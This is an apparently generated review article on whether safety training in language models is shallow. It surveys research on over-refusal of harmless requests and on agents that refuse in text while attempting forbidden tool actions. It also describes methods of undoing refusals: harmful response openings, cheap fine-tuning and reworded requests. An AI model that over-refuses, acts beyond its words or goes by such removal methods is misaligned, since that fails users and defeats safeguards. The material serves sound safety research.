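# Is safety training superficial? How the evidence for shallow alignment fits with the evidence for deeper safety mechanisms in language models

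## What is safety training, and what could it mean to call it superficial?

Safety training is the part of a language model's training meant to make it refuse harmful requests or otherwise avoid harm. Developers apply it late, after the model has learned language and much else from text. A chat model will usually decline when someone asks outright for help with a serious crime, but a small change to the prompt, the start of the reply or the model itself can be enough to make the refusals stop. One explanation is that safety training changes only the surface of a model and leaves the rest much as it was. Whether that is right depends partly on what "surface" means, and researchers have used "surface" and "deep" to mean several different things.

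### How a model learns to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Each step depends on all the text so far, including what the model has already written, so the opening words of a reply affect the probabilities of every later token.

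A language model turns input text into output probabilities through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32. Each layer receives a long list of numbers for every token, revises it and passes it on. These lists are the model's activations, and they differ from prompt to prompt. The model's weights, about eight billion numbers in this case, determine how each layer revises the lists. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Researchers look at activations to learn what a model computes about a particular request, but permanently changing its behaviour requires changing its weights.

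Language models are trained in two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. This produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular habit of answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with state governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, answered in two sentences. Post-training is all the later training that shapes behaviour, including safety training. It has usually been the smaller stage. By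 Lambert's figures, DeepSeek used only about 5% of the computing for its R1 model on post-training, though the share is growing across the field.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to teach refusal. It again trains the model to predict the next token, but on chosen examples, here harmful requests paired with written refusals. For a request *x* and a target reply *y*, training lowers the loss −Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎), which makes each token of the refusal more probable given the request and the refusal tokens before it. This can work with few examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from the released chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which gave harmful answers to 6.2% of the requests in a standard test. After fine-tuning on 256 more safety examples, it gave none. The share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, under whatever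 conditions the experimenter sets, is called the attack success rate.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using scores for whole replies. People choose the better of two replies, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. If people prefer refusals to harmful answers, refusals score higher. Developers usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to keep the model's outputs close to those of the model they started with. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a reward model. It adjusts the weights directly to make the preferred reply (the refusal)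 more likely relative to the rejected one.

### Three observations to be explained

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, sort safety tests by how hard they are to pass. Direct requests are the easiest, attacks that manipulate the text a model works on are harder, and attacks that alter its weights through fine-tuning are the hardest. The three small models they compared, each with 1.7 billion weights, all had attack success rates near zero on direct requests and differed only on the harder tests. This raises the question of why refusals that seem so reliable on direct requests fail on the harder tests.

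Safety-trained behavior can fail when someone rewords a request or moves it to a new setting. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless requests that eight models wrongly refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas replacing a word with no bearing on refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points. Those requests were harmless, so the fall in refusals was an improvement. But synonyms also made the models more likely to answer harmful prompts, and adding an alarming word with no role in the request made refusal more likely. Refusal evidently depends partly on the words in a request, regardless of what the request means.

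A change of setting can matter more. Many models now work as agents, with tools that let them do things like query a database or send a payment. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matched requests, written in one version for plain chat and in another for a model with tools. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool setting. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate of these failures, even though it refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, nearly the most of the five. The comparison is imperfect because the tool versions named particular tools, and so differed in wording as well as setting. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found a related problem in six larger commercial models that were then at the frontier. Every one of them sometimes refused in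 its written answer while attempting the forbidden action through its tools. There were 219 such cases even with explicit safety instructions in place.

Refusal also fails when a reply has already begun on a harmful course. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, Google's open model, the first tokens of a harmful answer and measured how often the models went on to produce harmful content. The attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as that opening grew longer. They attribute this to the training. People don't write example refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what comes after one.

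The remaining case is further fine-tuning, which was the first to draw wide attention. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now long out of date, but the result was striking because developers had used thousands or perhaps millions of data points for safety tuning. The paper also reported a result that is harder to explain, that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened safety too, though to a lesser extent.

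Later experiments found that fine-tuning on harmless data can severely weaken a model's safety. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the Llama-3.1-8B chat model on 100 harmless examples of instructions and answers, the success rate of attacks on it rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The model also lost some general ability, dropping from 69% to 55% on a broad test of knowledge, but refusal suffered far more. They tested only models with seven and eight billion weights, and leave open whether much larger ones would behave the same way.

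### What "deep" can refer to

Token depth is how far into a reply the effect of safety training reaches. Suppose training has made "I cannot" a very likely opening when the request is harmful, but has left the probabilities at the fiftieth token about where they were in the base model. The token depth is then only a few tokens, which Qi and colleagues (2024) called shallow safety alignment.

Layer depth is the position in the network, rather than in the reply, where a safety-relevant computation happens. One way to find it is activation patching, which copies activations from one run or model into another to test what they cause. Guo and colleagues took the final layer's activations at the start of the reply from a model that still refused and copied them into a fine-tuned version that no longer did. This restored 96.9% of the lost margin between refusing and complying words, which suggests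 that the computation happens near the end of the network. "Deep" is ambiguous here, because a late layer is far from the input but close to the output.

Weight localisation is the degree to which a behaviour depends on a small, identifiable set of weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which safety was highly localised: deleting a particular 3% of a model's weights made its safety collapse, while deleting a similar share elsewhere left its capabilities intact.

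Safety training could also be called superficial if it needs to add little information to the model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures this information as the length of the shortest program that brings a model up to a given score on a task. In some cases, 151 kilobytes was enough to adapt a model whose weights take up gigabytes. This sense of "superficial" is the closest to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which claims that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, while alignment selects a format for using them. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the figure doesn't show how much information refusal requires.

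Training-stage depth, finally, is how early in its training a model learned a safety-relevant tendency. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied this depth by training otherwise similar models on 600 billion tokens of text and introducing safety material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. A model first trained on refusals in post-training learns them later than any of these models.

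These measures need not move together, so one paper can call safety training "shallow" and another can call it "deep", and both can be correct. Ten examples contain very little information, but fine-tuning on them can slightly shift every weight in the network. A tendency learned early in pretraining might still depend on a small set of weights, or affect only the first words of a reply. The patching result above concerns a late layer at the first position of the reply, so it doesn't show what that layer does fifty tokens later.

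Durability, meaning how well safe behaviour survives later training or changes to the weights, should be kept separate from the other measures because they are supposed to predict it. If "shallow" meant "easily removed", the claim that shallow training is easily removed would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it. Sam and colleagues kept the two separate. They varied when the safety material started, then fine-tuned the finished models on harmless mathematics problems and measured how much safety was left. The earliest start was not best in every comparison, which could not happen if "early" and "durable" meant the same thing.

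Durability also depends on how the model is later trained. The Llama model that went to 75.4% after 100 harmless examples reached only 2.4% when Guo and colleagues used the same examples with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Both runs started from the same model, with the same depth in every sense above, so a single durability score for that model would hide the difference.

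### The competing accounts

Five explanations recur in the research, and each makes at least one prediction that experiments can check.

Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. If this surface-change account is right, training that also affects later tokens should make a model better at stopping after it has started a harmful reply.

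According to the narrow-coverage account, safety training covers far fewer kinds of input than pretraining did, so a model keeps abilities on inputs where it never learned to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) called this mismatched generalisation. It also identified a second cause of failure, competing objectives, in which training to follow instructions conflicts with training to be safe. If narrow coverage is the cause, failures should cluster where the model is capable but safety examples are sparse, and making models larger will not fix them.

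Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further fine-tuning tends to return a model to its pretrained behaviour because there is far more pretraining data than alignment data. This effect should be stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

In their sensitive-geometry account, Springer and colleagues argue that safety depends on a few directions in the space of possible weight changes, along which even a small step changes the model's output sharply. They also argue that ordinary fine-tuning bends towards those directions even when it starts at right angles to them. They predict mathematically that, if these conditions hold, the loss of safety early in fine-tuning grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so it is barely noticeable at first and then increases rapidly.

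Guo and colleagues defend the broken-routing account, in which a fine-tuned model still has internal information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones (harm recognition), but that information no longer triggers refusal. If so, repair should take few examples. In their experiments, after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero.

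These accounts do not all explain the same failures. Narrow coverage applies mainly to reworded requests and new settings, where the weights never change, while the pull of pretraining and the sensitive geometry are theories of what fine-tuning does. When two accounts address the same failure, a successful prediction may not decide between them. For example, broken routing predicts that safety can be restored with little training, but the same would be expected if safety training had only ever changed a few opening words, because the model would have little to relearn.

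## What does the superficial alignment hypothesis claim, and can it be measured?

The superficial alignment hypothesis began as a claim about post-training in general, and refusal was only a small part of the evidence for it. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed that alignment adds almost no knowledge or ability, and mainly teaches a model which of the formats it saw in pretraining to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model, and the paper tested this prediction.

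### Alignment from a few examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 pairs of prompts and replies, mostly from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, without reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people rated its answers as equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In a test on a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as much data of the same kind did not improve the helpfulness grades that ChatGPT gave its answers.

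Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit. The experiment is therefore rather weak evidence about refusal, though it is good evidence about the style of helpful answers.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used no fine-tuning. They first had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token of the answers when given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens on which the two models differed were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and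 safety warnings. The comparison favors the base model, though, because at each position it continues text that the chat model wrote, and it might never have begun the answer that way on its own.

Their second experiment removed this help. They gave base models a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens, made up of general instructions and three sample exchanges, one of which showed a considerate reply to someone who wanted to hurt a friend. ChatGPT rated the safety of the models' replies to 200 harmful prompts from 1 to 5. The base version of Llama 2 7B rose from 1.57 to 4.29, and to 4.97 with eight examples, while the chat version scored 5.00. The 70-billion-weight base model reached 4.88 with a single example, which was about renewable energy, although the instructions also included permission to refuse.

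Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so the base models must have drawn on pretraining or the prompt itself to produce these replies. This supports the hypothesis more directly than the fine-tuning result does, but it doesn't show whether a chat model, whose weights did change, produces its refusals in the same way.

### The objection from more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that these experiments had mostly rated chat answers, where style matters a lot. They fine-tuned base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step questions, and scored them on standard benchmarks. Accuracy P kept rising with the number of examples D, along a curve of the form P = *a*D^(1/*b*). For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, *a* was 19.5 and *b* was 7.7, so each tenfold increase in data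 multiplies accuracy by about 1.35. The fitted curve rises from about 36% at 100 examples to 62% at 7,500. For the same model on coding, ten times the data multiplied accuracy by only about 1.1.

They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting improved quickly and levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis would predict, but reasoning errors kept falling. A judge asked which answers it prefers can easily miss this improvement in reasoning, and preference ratings had been a large part of the case for the hypothesis. Of two models trained on 1,000 examples each, the one trained on the LIMA examples solved 14.7% of the mathematics problems and the one trained on mathematics solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time.

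Post-training could also add knowledge. When Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on news events that occurred after its pretraining data ended, its accuracy on direct questions about them rose from 8% to 65%. They concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

Part of this disagreement is about wording. Zhou and colleagues wrote that models learn "almost entirely" during pretraining and that a small set of examples could "sufficiently" tune them, but did not say what level of performance would be sufficient. Raghavendra and colleagues tested a stronger claim, that models learn entirely during pretraining and that a small number of examples raises performance to its maximum.

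### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues build the level of performance into the definition. A task T consists of a set of possible inputs, a probability for each of them, and a rule that grades any output. In school mathematics the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average grade over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

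C(T at δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it has to handle ordinary language as well as arithmetic. The next step is to let the program use a model's weights θ without counting their length:

C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

A model is (*b*, δ)-adaptable to the task if this conditional complexity is at most *b* bits. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many useful tasks, C(T at δ) is high but a pretrained model is (*b*, δ)-adaptable with a small *b* and a high δ.

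The task must be complex without the model, because otherwise a short program would be no evidence that the model learned anything relevant in pretraining. For example, a short program could teach a model a hundred news events, but a lookup table of the same events would also be short.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote Python programs that adapt a model by adding a prompt, fine-tuning on examples stored in the program, or attaching a small set of trained weights. The model compresses the stored text, so text it predicts well takes few bits. The program's length doesn't include standard software libraries or the work of finding the program, so a short program may be the product of long training on a large dataset.

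Some of the programs were very small. Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), most of it ordinary Python code, brought Olmo 3 32B, an openly released model, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%. On translation into French, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Following instructions took larger programs, and the best results came at a little over 1.25 megabytes.

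The same method separates the contributions of pretraining and post-training. With random weights, no program tried got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% in mathematics. With pretrained weights, it reached 67.6% using a program of about 5 million bits. The performance of pretrained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, levelled off only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped either model. Pretraining had made strong performance reachable, and post-training greatly shortened the program needed to reach it. Some of the shortening may have occurred simply because both models' post-training data included training material for these tests.

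This is a good answer to Raghavendra and colleagues. A small program can give a model most of its achievable accuracy on a task even if the last few points require far more information, so accuracy that keeps rising with data is compatible with the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not substantially improve on the 78.4% even with their largest programs, and suggest that going further may require considerably more information. However, they found no principled cut-off for a "small" program or a "high" score, so whether the hypothesis holds is no longer a yes-or-no question. They also could not estimate how long a program would need to be without any model, so they could not measure how much of the necessary information pretraining had supplied.

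The number of bits depends on the base model as well as the task. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, trained LoRA adapters, compressed them, and looked for the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. The same dataset needed different file sizes on different base models, and sometimes a dataset that needed a larger file than another on one model needed a smaller file on a different model. A behaviour such as refusal therefore doesn't take a fixed number of bits.

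*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the information a model absorbs in training helps it with new cases. The measure is the total number of bits needed to encode the training answers, using the model's predictions just before it trains on each one, minus the bits the finished model would need for the same number of new examples. The result is close to zero for random labels, which contain nothing general to learn. In the paper's simplified models, learning the format of an answer has a brief early effect, distinct from that of learning the ability to answer. This fits the finding that style settles after about 100 examples while reasoning keeps improving.

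None of these measurements concerned refusal. Even the instruction-following task only checked rules such as "use only lowercase".

### Changing only the final projection

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) did test safety in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, but they defined "superficial" differently. A language model's last layer outputs a list of numbers *h* that summarises the text so far. A final linear projection, the matrix W, turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues kept all of a base model's layers unchanged and added a correction ΔW to the projection, making the scores (W + ΔW)*h*. They trained the correction to minimise the KL divergence between the modified model's next-token probabilities and those of the chat version. They counted whatever this correction could reproduce as superficial.

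The table gives their results for Llama 2. The mathematics and truthfulness figures are shares of good answers, and lower scores are better on the last two measures.

| Measure | Model size | Base model | Base model with new projection | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, correct | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
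| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Most harmful rating, on harmful requests | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxicity score | 7B | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| | 13B | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The new projection recovered all of the gains in safety and toxicity. Chen and colleagues calculated that it recovered on average 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. The pattern was similar for Mistral 7B. The projection cut the share of most harmful replies from 92% to 12%, compared with 6% for the official chat version, but recovered only about a quarter of the gain in mathematics.

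For example, when asked for the total cost of some pastries, the model with the new projection set out the steps neatly, as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total of $694. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to reasoning and the use of context, but acknowledge that they do not fully understand it.

A change to only the last step of the computation can still contain a lot of information, because the projection has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the approach to Olmo 3 7B, it gave neither short programs nor high accuracy in mathematics. They see no reason to limit "superficial" to what a linear change can achieve.

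The experiment also doesn't show where ordinary post-training makes its changes, only that a correction at the last step can imitate the results. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied what post-training changed in how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, could separate the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not reflect this, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Laubrock then built hybrids from the lower layers of one training checkpoint and the upper layers of another. In the two models that allowed this comparison, the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers. So post-training had mostly altered how the models used information they already had, as the hypothesis suggests, but the changes were not confined to the end of the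 network. Refusing harmful requests is a very different task from judging authorship, and the location could well be different there.

### A safety measure that 200 bits can satisfy

Chen and colleagues' perfect safety scores also don't show whether a model refuses too much. Their safety test contained only harmful requests, and their toxicity test counted only toxic output, so neither would have penalised a model for refusing harmless requests. School mathematics questions would not reveal the problem either, because they are too unlike harmful requests to trigger a mistaken refusal.

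For example, suppose a simple program begins every reply of a base model with the words "I apologize, but I cannot". That is 25 characters, or 200 bits at 8 bits each, plus a few lines of code to insert them. A base model tends to continue a refusal that has already begun, so its replies to harmful requests will mostly look safe. But harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe, will get the same apology.

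Let *h* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and *g* the share of harmless requests that it answers. A test made up of harmful requests measures only *h*, which is close to 1 for this program. A test that scores (*h* + *g*)/2 gives the program about 0.5, because its *g* is close to 0. A model that answers everything also gets 0.5. So does a model that refuses at random, because any increase in *h* lowers *g* by the same amount.

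The 200-bit prefix solves the first test, but so does a program that uses no model and always prints an apology. Refusing harmful requests, scored alone, therefore has low task complexity, and solving it with a short program doesn't show what pretraining contributed. To score well above 0.5 on the second test, a program has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and it can be short only if the model already supplies most of what is needed to do that. The harmless requests must include some that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, because otherwise a short list of alarming words would work nearly as well.

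The difference shows up in real safety training. In *R1-ACT* (2025), a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights at first gave unsafe replies to 86.7% of harmful prompts and complied with 98.8% of the harmless prompts in a test of over-refusal. After training on 1,000 examples from a safety dataset called STAR-1, the unsafe share fell by 66 points to 20.8%, but compliance with harmless prompts fell to 34.0%. The average of the safe-reply share and the compliance rate, calculated as above, therefore rose by only about half a point, from 56.1% to 56.6%. Training on the paper's own set of 1,000 examples gave a better average of 68.4%, with 10.4% unsafe replies and 47.2% compliance. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that two kinds of safety training raised wrongful refusals in a larger model of the same family from 1.6% to 36.4% and 41.2%.

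Very small training sets can have the same effect. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), ten examples made reasoning models much safer, sometimes as safe as 1,000 examples did. But when all ten were harmful requests with replies built on the same template, the model learned to associate the template with refusal and refused many harmless requests.

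More examples do not necessarily help, either. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares ways of writing the training replies for Llama 3.1 8B. After training on 256 examples that simply stated a refusal, the model complied with 2% to 3% of harmful requests and a little under half of the harmless ones that looked harmful. With 2,048 such examples, it still complied with almost no harmful requests, but it complied with only 16% to 20% of the harmless look-alikes. The model did better with 1,024 examples that gave only the reasons for declining, complying with 1% to 3% of harmful requests and 64% to 71% of the harmless look-alikes. All three models would appear about equally safe if tested only on harmful requests.

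A short program that made a base model score well on both kinds of request would not show that the resulting safety was easy to remove. Ease of removal depends on the length of the shortest program that makes the safety-trained model behave harmfully, which can be very different from the length of the shortest program that makes the base model behave safely. For example, a few bytes of code can set a block of weights to zero, but restoring them without a copy may take as much information as the weights contained. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their measure to unsafe tasks to judge the risk of releasing a model's weights, but they ran no such experiment.

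The size of a change to the weights is also a poor guide. David and colleagues compressed one adapter in two ways. The version numerically closer to the original kept 3% of the improvement from fine-tuning, while the other kept 86%. The difference depended on which parts of the adapter the compression had damaged.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on a small dataset known to weaken refusals, and the share of its replies rated most harmful rose from 0% to 96%. They then added a linear correction to the model's output scores, using one they had extracted from the chat model before the fine-tuning. The share fell to 8%, and the model's score on a broad test of knowledge dropped by only one percentage point. The fine-tuning had overridden the refusals stored in the model's weights, but it did not change the correction because that was kept in a separate file.

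## Does safety training mainly change the first few words of a reply?

In 2024, Qi and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2025, much like the 200-bit program described above, which makes a base model look safe by starting every reply with an apology. They suspected that real safety training is similarly shallow and changes little beyond the opening words.

An extreme case shows why it would matter. The probability that a model gives a particular harmful reply *h* to a request *x* is the probability of the first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

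p(*h* | *x*) = p(*h*₁ | *x*) × p(*h*₂, *h*₃, … | *x*, *h*₁)

Training can reduce the probability of a harmful reply to zero by making the probability of its first token zero, even if the probability of the rest given that token stays at 1. The model would then never give the harmful reply on its own, but it would always finish the reply if someone else supplied the first token.

### Comparing chat models with their base models

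Qi and colleagues tested models on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. They had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 5 and counted only replies rated 5 as harmful. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

They then gave similar openings to the base models, which had no safety training, and let them write the rest. The table gives the share of replies that were harmful.

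| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions scored 0% and 2.1% with no opening supplied, so a five-word opening made the base models about as safe on this test as the safety-trained models. A likely reason is that people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they have just declined, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining.

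A change to the opening is therefore enough to produce safe replies to harmful requests. That doesn't show that safety training made only this change. To find out, Qi and colleagues compared the two versions of each model token by token, using KL divergence. If the chat model gives each possible next token *v* the probability p(*v*) and the base model gives it q(*v*), the divergence is

KL = Σ p(*v*) log( p(*v*) / q(*v*) )

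which is zero when the two models agree exactly. For example, suppose there are only two possible next tokens. If the base model gives one of them a probability of 5% and the chat model gives it 95%, the divergence is 2.65 (using natural logarithms). If the base model gives it 50% and the chat model 60%, the divergence is only 0.02.

Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers for the comparison, but the chat models would hardly ever write them, so they used answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused after fine-tuning. They fed each answer to the chat model and the base model and calculated the divergence between their next-token predictions at every position, given the request and the answer up to that point. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next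 token much as the base model did.

The difference between chat and base models would probably shrink somewhat with position even without safety training, since Lin and colleagues had already seen it shrink over ordinary answers. The curve is better evidence when combined with the earlier finding that chat models often continue a harmful answer begun for them. When its reply began with the first 5 tokens of the same answers used for the curve, the chat version of Llama 2 gave harmful replies in 42.1% of cases. The rate was 51.5% with 10 tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

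Most of the rise came within the first five tokens, which fits the account. But the rate then levelled off, and even after 40 harmful tokens more than four in ten replies did not get the top harmfulness rating. The model may have recovered and refused in some of these replies. Others may have been poor answers, since even the base model, which had no safety training, reached only 68.6%. Running the base model with the same openings would help separate refusals from poor answers.

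Shallow alignment would also explain why safety weakens under unusual sampling settings, which make the software pick less likely tokens more often. If refusal depends on how the reply opens, one unlikely first token can be enough to prevent it. When Qi and colleagues sampled replies under many settings and kept the most harmful one for each request, 54.9% of the requests had a harmful reply. This is a severe test, because a single harmful reply among many counts as a failure.

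### Fine-tuning and the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues next fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, 64 examples at a time, and tracked how it lost its safety. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. By then, the model had been trained on each example just under four times on average.

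At each token position they recorded the loss, the size of its gradient (which determines how strongly training changes the weights) and how far the model's predictions had moved from those of the original chat model. All three were largest over the first few tokens. This makes sense if the model nearly always opens with a refusal, because it then gives the first word of a compliant answer a very low probability, so the loss is high and training changes the weights strongly.

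That is a correlation, and the loss of safety might still have come from smaller changes later in the reply. Qi and colleagues tested this by changing the training objective so that fine-tuning was strongly limited in how far it could shift predictions for the first five tokens, but only weakly limited for later ones. The 100 harmful examples then raised the attack success rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. When the weak limit also applied to the first five tokens, the rate was 86.2%. Strong limits at every position kept the model safe, but also stopped it from learning much. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, it solved 2.1% of problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

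This is the best evidence that the opening matters causally, but Qi and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps of the protected runs. Without this gradual start, the protected model's attack success rate was 29.1% instead of 4.6%. They made a similar comparison on a harmless dataset of dialogue summaries, where ordinary fine-tuning had raised the attack success rate to 23.4%. The gradual start alone reduced this to 3.8%, whereas protecting the first tokens alone left it at 23.1%. So protecting the opening helps against harmful training data, but for these summaries the size of the early training steps seems to have mattered much more.

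### Why training might stop at the opening

As described earlier, training rarely shows a model how to recover from a harmful opening, but that doesn't explain why the later part of an ordinary refusal has so little effect. A refusal by Llama 2 can be more than 300 tokens long, and supervised fine-tuning calculates a loss for each token.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that once a reply has started as a refusal, the base model can already predict most of the later tokens, so those tokens give training little to correct. They attribute this to a model's tendency to continue a text in the way it has begun, which they call autoregressive consistency.

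The size of the correction follows from the loss. The score that the final projection gives a token *v* is called its logit, *z*ᵥ, and the probability of *v* is

pᵥ = exp(*z*ᵥ) / Σ exp(*z*ᵤ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If *c* is the token that actually comes next in the training example, the loss at that position is

L = −log p_c = −*z*_c + log Σ exp(*z*ᵤ)

Differentiating with respect to the logit of the correct token gives

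∂L/∂*z*_c = p_c − 1

Suppose the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05. The gradient on its logit is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95, so training pushes the logit up strongly. If a later word, such as "request" in "I cannot fulfill your request", has a probability of 0.99, its gradient is −0.01 and the push is 95 times weaker. The gradient on the first word also shrinks as training makes that word more likely. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, further training on such examples changes little at any position.

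Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that, after some position in the reply, the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. The squared entries of A = diag(p) − ppᵀ, the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits, then add up to less than 2ε. If the logits change with the weights at a rate of at most C, the probabilities after that position change at a rate below C√(2ε), which is about 0.14C for ε = 0.01.

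This bound limits how much later tokens contribute to each weight update. It also limits how much updates from the opening tokens change the probabilities of later ones. The second limit matters because a model uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first few words could otherwise easily change the rest of the reply.

The same reasoning applies to DPO, whose gradient is a weighted difference between the gradients for the refusal and the rejected harmful reply, but the base model must be good at predicting how both kinds of reply continue. To cover many training steps, Lyu and colleagues show that each step leaves the predictions of later tokens almost as confident as before, so the bound still holds at the next step with a slightly larger ε. But the proof requires a lower learning rate when there are more steps, which limits how far the weights can move in total. The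 theorem therefore applies to fairly light training and may not describe a developer's full post-training.

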